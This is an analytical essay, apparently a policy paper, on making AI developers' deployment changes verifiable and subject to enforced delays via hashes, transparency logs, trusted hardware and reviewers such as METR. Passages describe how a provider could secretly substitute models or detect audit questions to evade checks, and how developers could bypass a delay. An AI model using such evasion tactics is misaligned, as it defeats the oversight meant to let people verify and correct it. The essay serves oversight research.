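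ChatGPT users have had less warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users were attached to the older model and complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users objected again during those 15 days, but OpenAI removed the model as planned.

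A retirement notice looks more like a timelock than any other practice of AI developers does, because it is public, dated and specific. However, the developer still runs the servers and can switch the model off before the announced date. A customer with a contract might then claim compensation, but would still lose access to the model.

### Twelve days before Kimi's weights

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, according to The Next Web. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives 4 November as the date its weights became public. In the 12 days between, people could use the model on servers while Moonshot could still withdraw it.

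This is a sensible order in which to release an open model. Outsiders can test the model itself, which tells them far more than a report would, and the developer can still respond to what they find. But nothing obliged Moonshot to keep to this schedule. It could have published the weights on the second day or kept them private for good. If testers had found a serious danger on day 11, the company would have had no obligation to read their results before going ahead. A public commitment at launch to wait at least 12 days would have given testers a date to work towards and required little of Moonshot.

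### The mechanisms compared

The table scores each mechanism on the five conditions for a binding delay, and the scores involve some judgement. The vault is a Morpho version 2 vault with a seven-day delay on raising its limits, and the state laws are those modelled on California's.

| Mechanism | Fixed content | Public dates | No other route | No quick shortening | Someone able to act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
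| Vault timelock | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Executive Order 14409 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| State laws | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| EU duties | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Merger notification | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Drug-trial wait | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Retirement notice | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Kimi gap | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

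None of these examples guarantees that the public can review the final plan or model in advance. Merger and drug-trial filings set out a definite plan, but only for the authorities. Under the executive order, officials test a nearly final model, which the developer may still change. State laws and the EU require reports that describe a model but don't prevent later changes to it. Kimi's users could test the hosted version but had no guarantee that the published weights would match.

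The agencies that review mergers keep the filings confidential, though large companies often announce the timetable themselves. Kimi's launch date was public, but no rule set the earliest date its weights could be released.

A waiting period can delay a change only if there is no other route to making it. The vault's delay covers only the functions its curator has chosen, so fees, for example, may change without notice. Small mergers do not need a filing. Once a drug application is in effect, the company can add a new study to it without another 30-day wait if it files the plan and an ethics committee approves.

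No quick shortening: Companies cannot shorten the merger or drug-trial wait themselves, but the agencies can end either one early.

A waiting period needs someone who can act before it ends, and that ability is often limited. A vault may not have enough cash for everyone who wants to leave, and its owner can remove a sentinel at once. The executive order gives officials time to press for changes, but outsiders do not know that a review is under way. The EU's AI Office may hear about a model months before release but receive the report on its risks only on release day. Customers of a retiring model can switch to another but cannot keep the old one. Kimi's 12-day wait gave security teams a chance to prepare for the release of the weights, but no power to stop it.

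## What a public record of a pending change would show outsiders

Most arrangements that AI developers work under fall short of the first two conditions for a binding delay, fixed content and public dates. A developer could mostly meet both by publishing an entry for each deployment change (any change to what it runs for users) before the change takes effect. No frontier developer appears to publish such entries, so the example below is invented. It covers an update to a chatbot's weights and system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message).

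| Item | Example entry | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the new weights | 9c41… | Whether a file produced later is the one the developer had on 1 March |
| Hash of the new system prompt | 5be0… | The same, for the prompt |
| Description | "Answers more questions about laboratory methods" | What the developer says it is changing |
| Test results | Refuses 91% of dangerous chemistry requests, down from 96% | What the developer says it measured |
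| Timestamp | Noon, 1 March | The latest time at which the developer could have fixed the files |
| Effective date | Noon, 15 March | When the developer promises to start using them |

### How a hash and a timestamp work

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital letter, the string begins 185f8db3. Hashing a file that contains all of a model's weights also produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

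To prove the date as well, the developer has to put the hash somewhere it can't edit later, such as an Ethereum transaction or a transparency log, which is a public record that nobody can alter without detection. If the hash was recorded at noon on 1 March, the developer must have had the file by then, but may have had it earlier.

When the developer publishes the prompt on 15 March, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the entry. The two won't match if the developer has changed even one character.

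A hash hides the contents of a long file well, but outsiders can guess the contents of a short, predictable one. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0.90 for danger, and the developer plans to lower that limit to 0.80. A rival can hash all 101 settings from 0.00 to 1.00 in well under a second and see which one matches the published hash. The usual fix is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveal both later.

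A developer could also hash five different prompts on 1 March and reveal only the one that suits it on 15 March. If it never reveals the prompt behind a hash, that hash commits it to very little, so the record has to allow only one file per component for each change.

### Reading a model change and reading a vault change

Nobody can tell from a hash how big a change is. If a developer rounds a model's weights to save computing power, their hash changes even if the model's answers barely do. Adding one sentence to the system prompt leaves the hash of the weights unchanged but may greatly change the model's behaviour. The entry therefore needs a separate hash for every part that affects the answers, including filters and tools. It also needs the plain description, because readers can't work out the developer's reasons from hashes.

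Outsiders can hash Kimi's weights because anyone can download them, but they can't hash the weights that OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers. For these closed models, they would have to trust the company's account of what is running or rely on attestation, a chip's signed record of the software it has loaded.

Depositors in a Morpho vault can learn much more about a pending change, because the queue contains the instruction itself. A depositor with some technical skill can copy the current state of the blockchain to her own computer, run the change there and look at the result. If the change raises a limit from $10 million to $100 million, everyone who runs it will see the same new limit. She also has to check that nobody can swap the underlying code before the change executes, as the attacker did at Tornado Cash.

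Even if a model's weights were published in full, users could not read its behaviour from those billions of numbers. They would have to run tests, and they might not ask the right questions. Two competent testers could reach different conclusions about the same model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that even if inspectors can prove they tested the right model, they may be unable to verify many of its important properties because the science of testing is at an early stage.

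The test results in an entry in the public record are weaker evidence than they look. The developer may have tested an earlier version, or run ten tests and reported only the best four. Letting outsiders try the pending model would give them better evidence, provided the developer then deploys that same version. OpenAI's partners and Kimi's users were able to try pending models in 2026.

### xAI's published prompts

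xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has kept a public record of one kind of change, but without a delay. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, getting around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

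The promise did not include a waiting period. On 6 July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Reporters found the instruction within about a day. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

Publishing the change worked to the extent that reporters read it and wrote about it before the worst of the posts, but by then the instruction was already live. With a seven-day delay, they would have had until 13 July to make their case, and xAI could have dropped the line before it did any harm.

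A delay on the published file might still not have prevented the incident. On 12 July, xAI blamed an update to other code, which had accidentally added discarded instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. One of these was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If that account is right, the file on GitHub did not contain everything that Grok received, and the record did not meet the condition that there be no other route for a change to reach Grok.

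A file's history on GitHub is also fairly weak evidence of when an edit was made, because whoever makes the edit can choose its date and the file's owner can rewrite the history. Copies that other people have saved are better evidence.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders could try to check the record by testing the model that the developer serves. But Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that someone who uses a hosted model today cannot check that the answers come from the model the developer names.

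Researchers have mostly studied a commercial version of this problem, in which a company sells access to a well-known model but secretly serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to do this. The company can serve a quantized copy, whose weights it has rounded to save computing. It can send a random subset of requests to the substitute, or recognise the questions in a standard test and use the real model only for those. It can also limit what it discloses with each answer, so an auditor has less evidence.

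*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhu who wrote the changelog study) compares the hosted model with a genuine copy that the auditor runs locally. The auditor asks the hosted model a question, asks the local copy the same question many times, scores all the answers and checks where the hosted one ranks. If the two models are the same, the hosted answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 200 questions, for example, about 20 hosted answers should fall in the lowest tenth. If 50 do, the models almost certainly differ.

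The tests covered quantized models, models retrained to be harmful, hidden jailbreak prompts and complete model replacements. The method detected substitutions more reliably than earlier methods given the same limited number of questions. Its questions also look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily spot the audit and switch back to the real model.

Partial substitution is harder to catch. Developers often try a new version on a small share of users, and a developer with a public delay might be tempted to do this during the wait. If it gives the new version to a fraction f of requests, the chance that an auditor's n questions reach it at least once is

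1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5%, an auditor who asks 50 questions has a 92% chance of reaching the new version at least once. With f at 1%, the chance drops to 39%, and the auditor needs about 300 questions to raise it to 95%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the auditor still has to recognise the odd answer.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method for detecting partial substitution, in which a provider answers some requests with a model other than the one it claims to serve. Honest providers also differ from one another, because each chooses its own default system prompt and its own settings for how random or repetitive the answers may be. These choices tend to shift all the answers slightly, while partial substitution produces a few answers that are very unlikely for the claimed model. The method looks for those few answers.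 It detected low rates of substitution with a small number of questions, kept false alarms under control across a range of honest providers, and did better than versions of the ranking method adapted to the same task.

That solution is awkward for a public record of deployment changes, because *API-TAIL* treats a different system prompt as harmless variation and tries not to flag it. A new system prompt caused the trouble at xAI. An auditor who wants to catch unannounced prompt changes has to accept more false alarms.

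The larger limit is that both methods need something to compare the hosted model with. Zhu and colleagues use a copy of the genuine weights, so an auditor can check a company that hosts Kimi but not OpenAI's service for its closed models. Outsiders can save a closed model's answers in February and compare them with its answers in March. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but not what. If the public record had no entry for that period, outsiders would then have strong grounds for a complaint.

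Anthropic and researchers at several universities have built a prototype, FlashProve, that could remove the need for a comparison copy. The developer first commits to a model. A cryptographic proof then shows, without revealing the weights, that a particular answer came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify promises about the pace of AI development. Combined with a delay, the proofs could show that an answer given on 10 March came from the old model, as listed in the public record.

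Proving every answer still takes far too much computing for everyday use. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. But a developer could prove one answer in a thousand with roughly 7% to 10% more computing. Users would have to choose which answers to check after receiving them, because otherwise the developer could use the promised model only for answers it knew would be checked.

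### Who gets out in time

Even accurate public information helps some people much more than others. Celsius, which took cryptocurrency deposits and lent them out, stopped withdrawals on 12 June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy a month later, owing money to 542,333 customers, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Blockworks' *Whales Caused Crypto Banks To Go Belly Up in 2022, Study Finds* reports that accounts with more than $500,000 withdrew at the highest rate, and that about 35% of withdrawals came from customers with over $1 million.

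Zbandut and Goldstein cite a study by Appel, Grennan and colleagues that followed 492,000 Celsius depositors. When Celsius froze withdrawals, institutions had a smaller share of their money trapped than comparable retail customers, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Depositors from societies that defer more to authority tended to believe the chief executive's reassurances despite warning signs, and they withdrew later.

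Anyone could read the public blockchains, but Celsius was a centralised lender and much of its business was not recorded on them. Large clients may have known more, so the gap can't be attributed to attention alone. It might be smaller in a vault, where everyone can read the whole balance sheet, or larger, because a vault's records are harder to understand than a chief executive's reassurances.

For AI models, the people reading the public record would probably be journalists, researchers and large business customers. That could be enough to protect other users if one of these readers can persuade the developer to stop the change. If they can only protect themselves, a bank with a security team will have tested the new model before 15 March, while most users won't know that anything has changed.

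### What the public version left out

What readers can learn also depends on how much the developer chooses to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) to review parts of it, including the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

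Even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring. A hash of that report would not have helped, because the report would have matched it. A hash of the private version would at least have let a reviewer confirm later which document it had seen.

The report's account of research speed has a similar gap. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just under double, and the company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but conceded that more than double was plausible. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a danger threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*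 (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The price of publishing early

Developers have reasons to withhold information. If an entry describes a new ability and gives a date, rivals can copy the idea or bring forward their own launch. If it lists 15 March as the date a filter will start blocking a certain jailbreak, attackers learn that the jailbreak works until then.

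The problem with attackers is fairly easy to reduce if only changes that loosen a filter have to wait. The developer can then tighten a filter before publishing the entry. When it plans to loosen one, it can describe which requests the filter will start to allow without publishing the filter's code.

The competitive harm to developers varies more. The waits before GPT-5.6's public release and the publication of Kimi's weights each lasted almost two weeks, so a delay of that length can't be ruinous. But OpenAI and Moonshot had already finished their models, and an entry revealing how a developer trained a model would help a rival much more than one giving a launch date.

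A sealed hash lets a developer commit to a file without showing it to anyone, but people can't object to something they can't read. The developer could publish the file partway through the wait, which would give rivals less warning but also leave everyone else less time to object. The table follows a change that the developer records on 1 March and puts into effect on 31 March.

| Arrangement | The public can read it from | Days left to respond |
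|---|---|---|
| Open from the start | 1 March | 30 |
| Sealed, then opened halfway | 16 March | 15 |
| Sealed until it takes effect | 31 March | 0 |

The time people have to respond starts only when the file is opened, so a developer that advertises a 30-day delay but keeps the file sealed for 29 days gives them one day. The developer might also fail to open the file on schedule. Some encryption schemes remove the developer's control over the opening by relying on an outside network, such as drand, to release the key at a set time.

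### Reviewers who can see everything

A developer could instead show the sealed file to a trusted reviewer. METR has done this kind of review several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text in March, including five passages cut from the public version, and METR judged the cuts against four criteria. Readers then at least learn whether someone outside the company thinks the cuts were reasonable.

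The arrangement came under more strain in the autumn. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using about fifteen staff interviews and internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

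The public had METR's judgement but little means of testing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. A reviewer is therefore giving an expert opinion, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge it.

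Others doubt that the reviewers are independent enough. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though a bank can't dismiss its regulator. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it grants.

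The November assessment supports part of that criticism, since Anthropic controlled both the scope of the work and what METR could publish. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, but it criticised them anyway. It had also secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which they would not know from a report that only the company had edited.

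Reviewing a pending change would be easier than reviewing a whole company's risk. A reviewer given the sealed file on 1 March could confirm that the public description was accurate, that the developer had run the tests on that version and that the entry left out nothing important. The reviewer could then publish its findings with the file's hash. Once the developer made the file public, anyone could use the hash to check that the reviewer had read the same file.

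## How a delay could bind servers that the developer controls

A Morpho curator can't lend to a new market before the timelock runs out, because the vault's money moves only through the contract. An AI developer's model is a set of files on machines that the developer owns or rents, and its engineers can load different files at any time. A developer could publish a hash of new weights on 1 March and promise not to use them until 15 March, but start using them on 2 March. The public record might later help show that the developer broke its promise, but it would not have prevented the switch.

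The delay binds only if something other than the developer's promise keeps the new model from reaching users early. Engineers have already built parts of such a system to keep users' data private from whoever runs the server. Apple runs one version, and companies that use dstack, an open-source framework, run another. FlexHEG, which is still only a proposal, would build the restriction into AI chips.

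### How a server can show what it is running

All three depend on protected hardware. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have. The operator can start or stop the program, but can't read or alter it while it runs.

The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and adds the result to a register in the chip. In Intel's version, as zkSecurity (2025), a firm that audited dstack, explains, software can extend these registers but not reset them. If a register holds R and the next piece of software has hash m, the new value is

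R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Loading the same software in the same order always gives the same final value, known as the measurement, and changing any piece gives a different one. The chip signs the final values together with the public key that the server uses for encrypted connections. A user who checks the signature learns what the server loaded and that her connection ends at that server.

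She still needs to know which measurements to accept, and a transparency log can supply the list. The log's operator regularly publishes a signed summary hash computed from every entry. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the summary, so anyone who had kept an earlier summary could detect the change. Google's *Transparent Logging* notes that a log can also hold the hash of a software package that is not yet available. A log could therefore record pending changes.

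A log alone does not prevent problems. Browser makers and website owners use such logs to monitor the companies that issue security certificates. The logs help people find a bad certificate after it is issued, but they "do not themselves prevent misissuance", as the IETF, which sets internet standards, warns. Prevention requires users' devices to reject anything that is missing from the log.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

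Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, it works as follows:

1. Apple enters the measurements of a new software release in a public transparency log.
2. A server starts with that release, and its chip attests to what it has loaded.
3. A user's phone receives a list of available servers and checks their certificates and measurements.
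4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

If Apple ran unlisted software on a server, phones would not send that server any data it could decrypt. Apple therefore has to list a release before using it, which no AI developer's changelog guarantees.

However, the log entry may be only minutes old. Apple describes no minimum time between logging a release and using it. It promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if related software updates become available first. A release logged on 1 March could start handling requests that day, while researchers might have only its hash until 30 May.

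Apple could add a delay by making phones reject any release that had been in the log for less than 14 days. Phones already check the log, so the main additions would be a reliable date for each entry and an exception for urgent security fixes. But Apple also writes the phone's software and could remove the rule in an update, so the delay would bind the people who run Apple's servers more firmly than the company itself.

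The log may also miss some changes to the service's behavior. ConductAtlas, which tracks edits to companies' documents, captured the contents list of a recent version of Apple's security guide. The list includes settings and cloud-distributed assets that Apple can use "to manage node behavior during boot sessions". Apple says the attestation covers all the code on a server, but a setting can affect behavior as much as code, as xAI found when stray instructions reached Grok's prompt. Unless a delay on new releases also covered such settings, the developer could still use them to change the service without waiting.

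### A list that a smart contract controls

dstack keeps its list of approved software in a smart contract. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe a key service that runs on its own protected machines and generates secret keys for each application. When a server starts, it sends its attestation to the key service, which looks for the measurement in the contract's list. If the measurement is there, the service releases the application's keys. Without them, the server can't decrypt the application's stored data or obtain the certificate that identifies it to users.

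To upgrade an application, its developers publish the new version and submit its hash to the contract. A set group of keyholders, which can include outside auditors as well as the developers, then approves it. The key service releases keys to servers running the new version only after this approval. An administrator with full control of the machines can start different software on them, but that software will not receive the keys.

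The timelock is optional. Phala, which develops dstack, describes a basic arrangement in its *On-chain Governance Model* where an administrator can change the list immediately. Phala considers this suitable only for development and testing. For production, it recommends five to seven keyholders from at least two organisations, approval by two thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Anyone can execute the change after the delay, as in a Morpho vault.

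Phala's documented process also delays removals from the list. If a listed version has a security hole, the key service keeps accepting it until the delay ends. Phala says this is intentional, because it keeps every change open to review. A guardian who could only remove entries, much like a Morpho sentinel, could safely act without the delay.

At least one live dstack service has no delay. Lit Protocol, which manages cryptographic keys for other developers' software, requires two of its four keyholders to approve each new version. Before signing, they are supposed to confirm that the hash comes from reviewed code, recompute it themselves and read the changes since the last release. Their approval takes effect as soon as they execute it. Lit tells customers who want a mandatory review period that they can run their own copy and put a timelock in front of it.

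### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose restricting what AI chips will run. They would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would inspect everything going in and out and could block operations that broke a rule. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and the sophistication of the rules.

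They mainly have agreements between countries in mind, but one of their mechanisms resembles a timelock. In a "binding commitment", a chip's owner would accept rules that they could not revoke for a fixed period, and the chip could prove to others that the rules were in force. For example, an AI developer might commit its chips to run only models whose hashes had been public for at least 14 days.

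A fixed-period commitment gives less assurance as it nears its end. If the developer commits its chips for 90 days from 1 March, the commitment ends on 30 May. On 29 May, outsiders can count on the rule for only one more day. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants promise to renew well before the end, so that everyone else has warning if one of them doesn't. To give at least 14 days' warning, the developer would have to renew by 16 May.

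Petrie and colleagues also suggest that when neither of two rivals wants to commit first, they could take turns committing some of their chips, so that each risks only a little before seeing whether the other follows.

### New weights under a 14-day delay

Suppose a dstack-like system enforced the delay for the hypothetical chatbot update recorded on 1 March. No frontier developer is known to use such a system. The chatbot's app would connect only to servers that hold a certificate from the key service. Each server's configuration file would contain the hashes of the weights and the system prompt, and the server software would not load files that don't match them. Without that check, the program could load any model even though the chip had measured the program correctly.

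| Step | What outsiders can check | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Late February: the developer hashes the new weights, adds the hash to the configuration file and calculates the new measurement | Whether the published software and configuration give that measurement | The developer, or a reviewer with access, about what the weights do |
| Noon, 1 March: four of six keyholders approve the measurement, and the delay starts | The measurement, the approvals and the end date | The keyholders, to have checked what they approved |
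| 1 to 15 March: the old weights stay in use | The pending entry, and attestations from the servers they connect to | The chip makers, and anyone with the power to cancel |
| Noon, 15 March: someone executes the change | Whether the new measurement is on the list | The contract's code and the blockchain |
| A server loads the new weights, and its chips attest to the measurement | The signatures and the measurement | The chip makers |
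| The key service finds the measurement on the list and releases the keys | The service's source code and its own attestation | Whoever approves the key service's software |
| A user's app connects to the server | The server's certificate | Whoever wrote the app, usually the developer |

If the developer starts a server with the new weights on 10 March, the server will run, but the key service won't find the server's measurement on the list. The server won't get a certificate, so the app won't connect to it. Lit describes the same outcome for a version that its staff deploy before the keyholders approve it.

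The system works only if the key service withholds something that the developer does not already have. Withholding a key to the encrypted weights would achieve little, because the developer has an unencrypted copy. A certificate is more useful because its private key never leaves the protected machines, so the developer can't copy it to an unapproved server.

On Lit's service, an approved version's hash stays on the list until the keyholders remove it, so Lit can return to that version without asking anyone if an update goes wrong. But if the weights released on 15 March fix a dangerous weakness, the developer could restore the vulnerable model on 16 March with no notice. Removing the old entry after a few days would then rule this out, but the developer could no longer return quickly to the old model if the new one failed later.

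### A second copy on another server

The most serious gap is that the developer can run its copy of the new weights elsewhere. During the 14-day delay, it could give the model to its own staff or to selected customers through a separate service, or release a second app that does not check certificates. The delay protects only people whose software checks that the server is approved.

Most products in this field do not try to close that gap, because they protect the model's owner from other people. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes an arrangement in which the model's owner keeps the encryption keys and releases them only to machines that pass attestation. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, similarly lets a model provider restrict its weights to an approved serving application on a customer's machines, according to the Agentic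 AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The standard is at an early stage, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Both arrangements make customers or cloud companies follow the developer's rules but do not constrain the developer.

FlexHEG chips could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other chips could decrypt them, so the developer might never hold a freely usable copy. A developer could also account for all the work its chips had done. If the recorded jobs added up to a data centre's full capacity, none would be left for a secret job. But neither method covers ordinary chips that already hold an unencrypted copy of the weights.

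Even inside the system, the contracts' owners may be able to change the rules. Morpho's vault contracts are immutable, but Phala's documentation includes a procedure for upgrading dstack's contracts. In the recommended arrangement, an upgrade needs the same approvals and the same wait as any other change. The delay also has to cover every contract that matters, and these may have different owners. Lit controls the list of approved versions of its application, but Phala controls the list of approved operating systems and key services, which two of three keyholders must agree to change. Everything Lit's list guarantees depends on Phala's, so a 14-day delay on Lit's list would offer much less protection if Phala's could change overnight.

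Outsiders also need to connect a measurement to source code they can read. A reproducible build, which dstack's operating system supports, lets them compile the published code and get an identical file with the same hash. For the key service, Zhou and colleagues instead have a protected machine compile the code and attest to the source it used. Neither method helps much with weights. Few outsiders could afford to train a frontier model again, and they probably wouldn't get an identical file if they did. Outsiders can confirm that the server is using the weights file the developer listed, but they can't tell from the hash how the developer made it.

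Finally, users have to trust the company whose chips sign the attestations. For dstack, these are Intel and NVIDIA, which have no obvious interest in helping a developer skip a delay. For its original servers, Apple designs the chip, approves the software, runs the service and writes the phone software that checks it, but it has an unaffiliated observer monitor its inspection of new servers. For the servers it now uses in Google's data centres, Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that at least two independent vendors must vouch for any component that could leak user data if compromised.

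Hardware can have flaws even when its maker is honest. Zhou and colleagues exclude direct attacks on the chips from their threat model, and they acknowledge that a compromise may be hard to detect. A vault's depositors don't face this problem in the same form, because many independent computers check each transaction and the result doesn't depend on any single manufacturer's signature.

### What the audits found

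zkSecurity's two consultants examined parts of dstack for about three weeks in May and June 2025. Phala's *dstack Security Audit* lists 12 findings, of which one was high risk, six medium, three low and two informational. The high-risk finding was that the startup firmware trusted software under the control of the machine's operator. That is a serious fault in a system meant to restrain the operator. Phala says it has corrected the configuration.

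The audit did not cover the whole key service, and zkSecurity recommended reviewing it further. The 14-day delay in the example depends on this service, because the contract's list would have no effect if the service released keys too readily.

In January 2026 an independent researcher, Rahul Saxena, reported more problems in the software that checks attestations. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) rates one of them critical, because the software did not properly verify who had signed an attestation. Phala fixed the faults it accepted and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Phala had also been displaying GPU attestations without verifying them cryptographically. It has corrected that, but in February it still listed a startup check of the GPU's protected mode as future work. Phala rated the GPU issue as low risk, but it matters more for a delay on model changes because the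 GPU does most of the model's computation.

These reviews take a lot of expert time. NCC Group (2025) spent at least 85 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to Apple's system, including its transparency log. Users can't do this work themselves, so in practice they rely on the auditors as well as the chip makers.

### Speed and scale

Protected hardware adds far less overhead than FlashProve's cryptographic proofs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on one machine with the protection on and off. For a 229-billion-parameter model, the protection reduced a well-configured server's output by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Some standard configurations lost 30% to 40%, mostly because the software sent instructions from the main processor to the GPU one at a time, and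 the protection slows each one. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower.

An older chip with less tuning did worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two smaller models on a single GPU:

| Model | Unprotected output (tokens per second) | Protected output (tokens per second) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,459 | 1,239 | 15% |
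| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 994 | 820 | 17% |

The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides each gap by the protected figure. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar systems to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity. The two studies differed in models and software as well as chips, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer hardware.

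Neither study answers the question for the largest services. The largest model Asad and Grunseid tested had 397 billion parameters and ran on one machine. They did not test models spread across several machines, where they expect efficient protection to be harder to provide. They also assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the overhead of the protection.

Apple comes closest to running such a system at frontier scale. Since June 2026 it has been extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding features, which use models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs now handle some of this work in their protected mode. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Google is also expanding its own service. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026)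 describes a new store of user data that works across devices.

Use among companies that sell access to models is more limited. dstack's project page lists OpenRouter and NEAR AI as production users. Cohere offers its business customers a protected service and plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check it, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. Anthropic has published a design for protecting both weights and user data, written with the security company now called Irregular, but the publication doesn't show that the design is in use.

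None of these companies is known to make a new model wait on a public list before serving it. They have commercial reasons to install the hardware, since it protects customers' data and makes weights harder to steal. A December 2025 essay, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. If they do, much of the technology for an enforced delay will already exist. Each company will still decide whether its list has a waiting period and whether its other services must follow it.

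## Whether the comparison holds when a company decides in private

A waiting period on approved servers would still let an AI developer make every decision about its models in private. The argument that the delay would bind the developer anyway depends on the five conditions: the content is fixed, the dates are public, there is no other route, the delay can't be shortened quickly, and someone is able to act in time. If all five hold, a public delay would be a verifiable commitment. No company or researcher appears to have made this argument for frontier models.

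A depositor can check most of these premises for a vault by reading its contract, but outsiders would need separate evidence for each one in the case of an AI developer. It would be especially hard to prove that no other route exists.

### Objections from company practice

Content is easier to keep fixed when changes are rare. Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, counted 133 proposals at Compound up to November 2022, or about one a week. A chatbot's developer may adjust a prompt, a filter or a tool several times a day. If it makes three changes a day and each waits 14 days, 42 are pending at once, and nobody can test all the ways they might combine. The developer could instead group its changes into one release every two weeks, which people could test as a whole, and exempt changes that only tighten a safeguard. Some harmless improvements would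 then reach users later.

Publishing dates in advance is probably the easiest premise to meet, because a timelock needs only an earliest date, and a developer that runs late breaks no promise. Setting a date is still hard for a company that doesn't know when it will be ready. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

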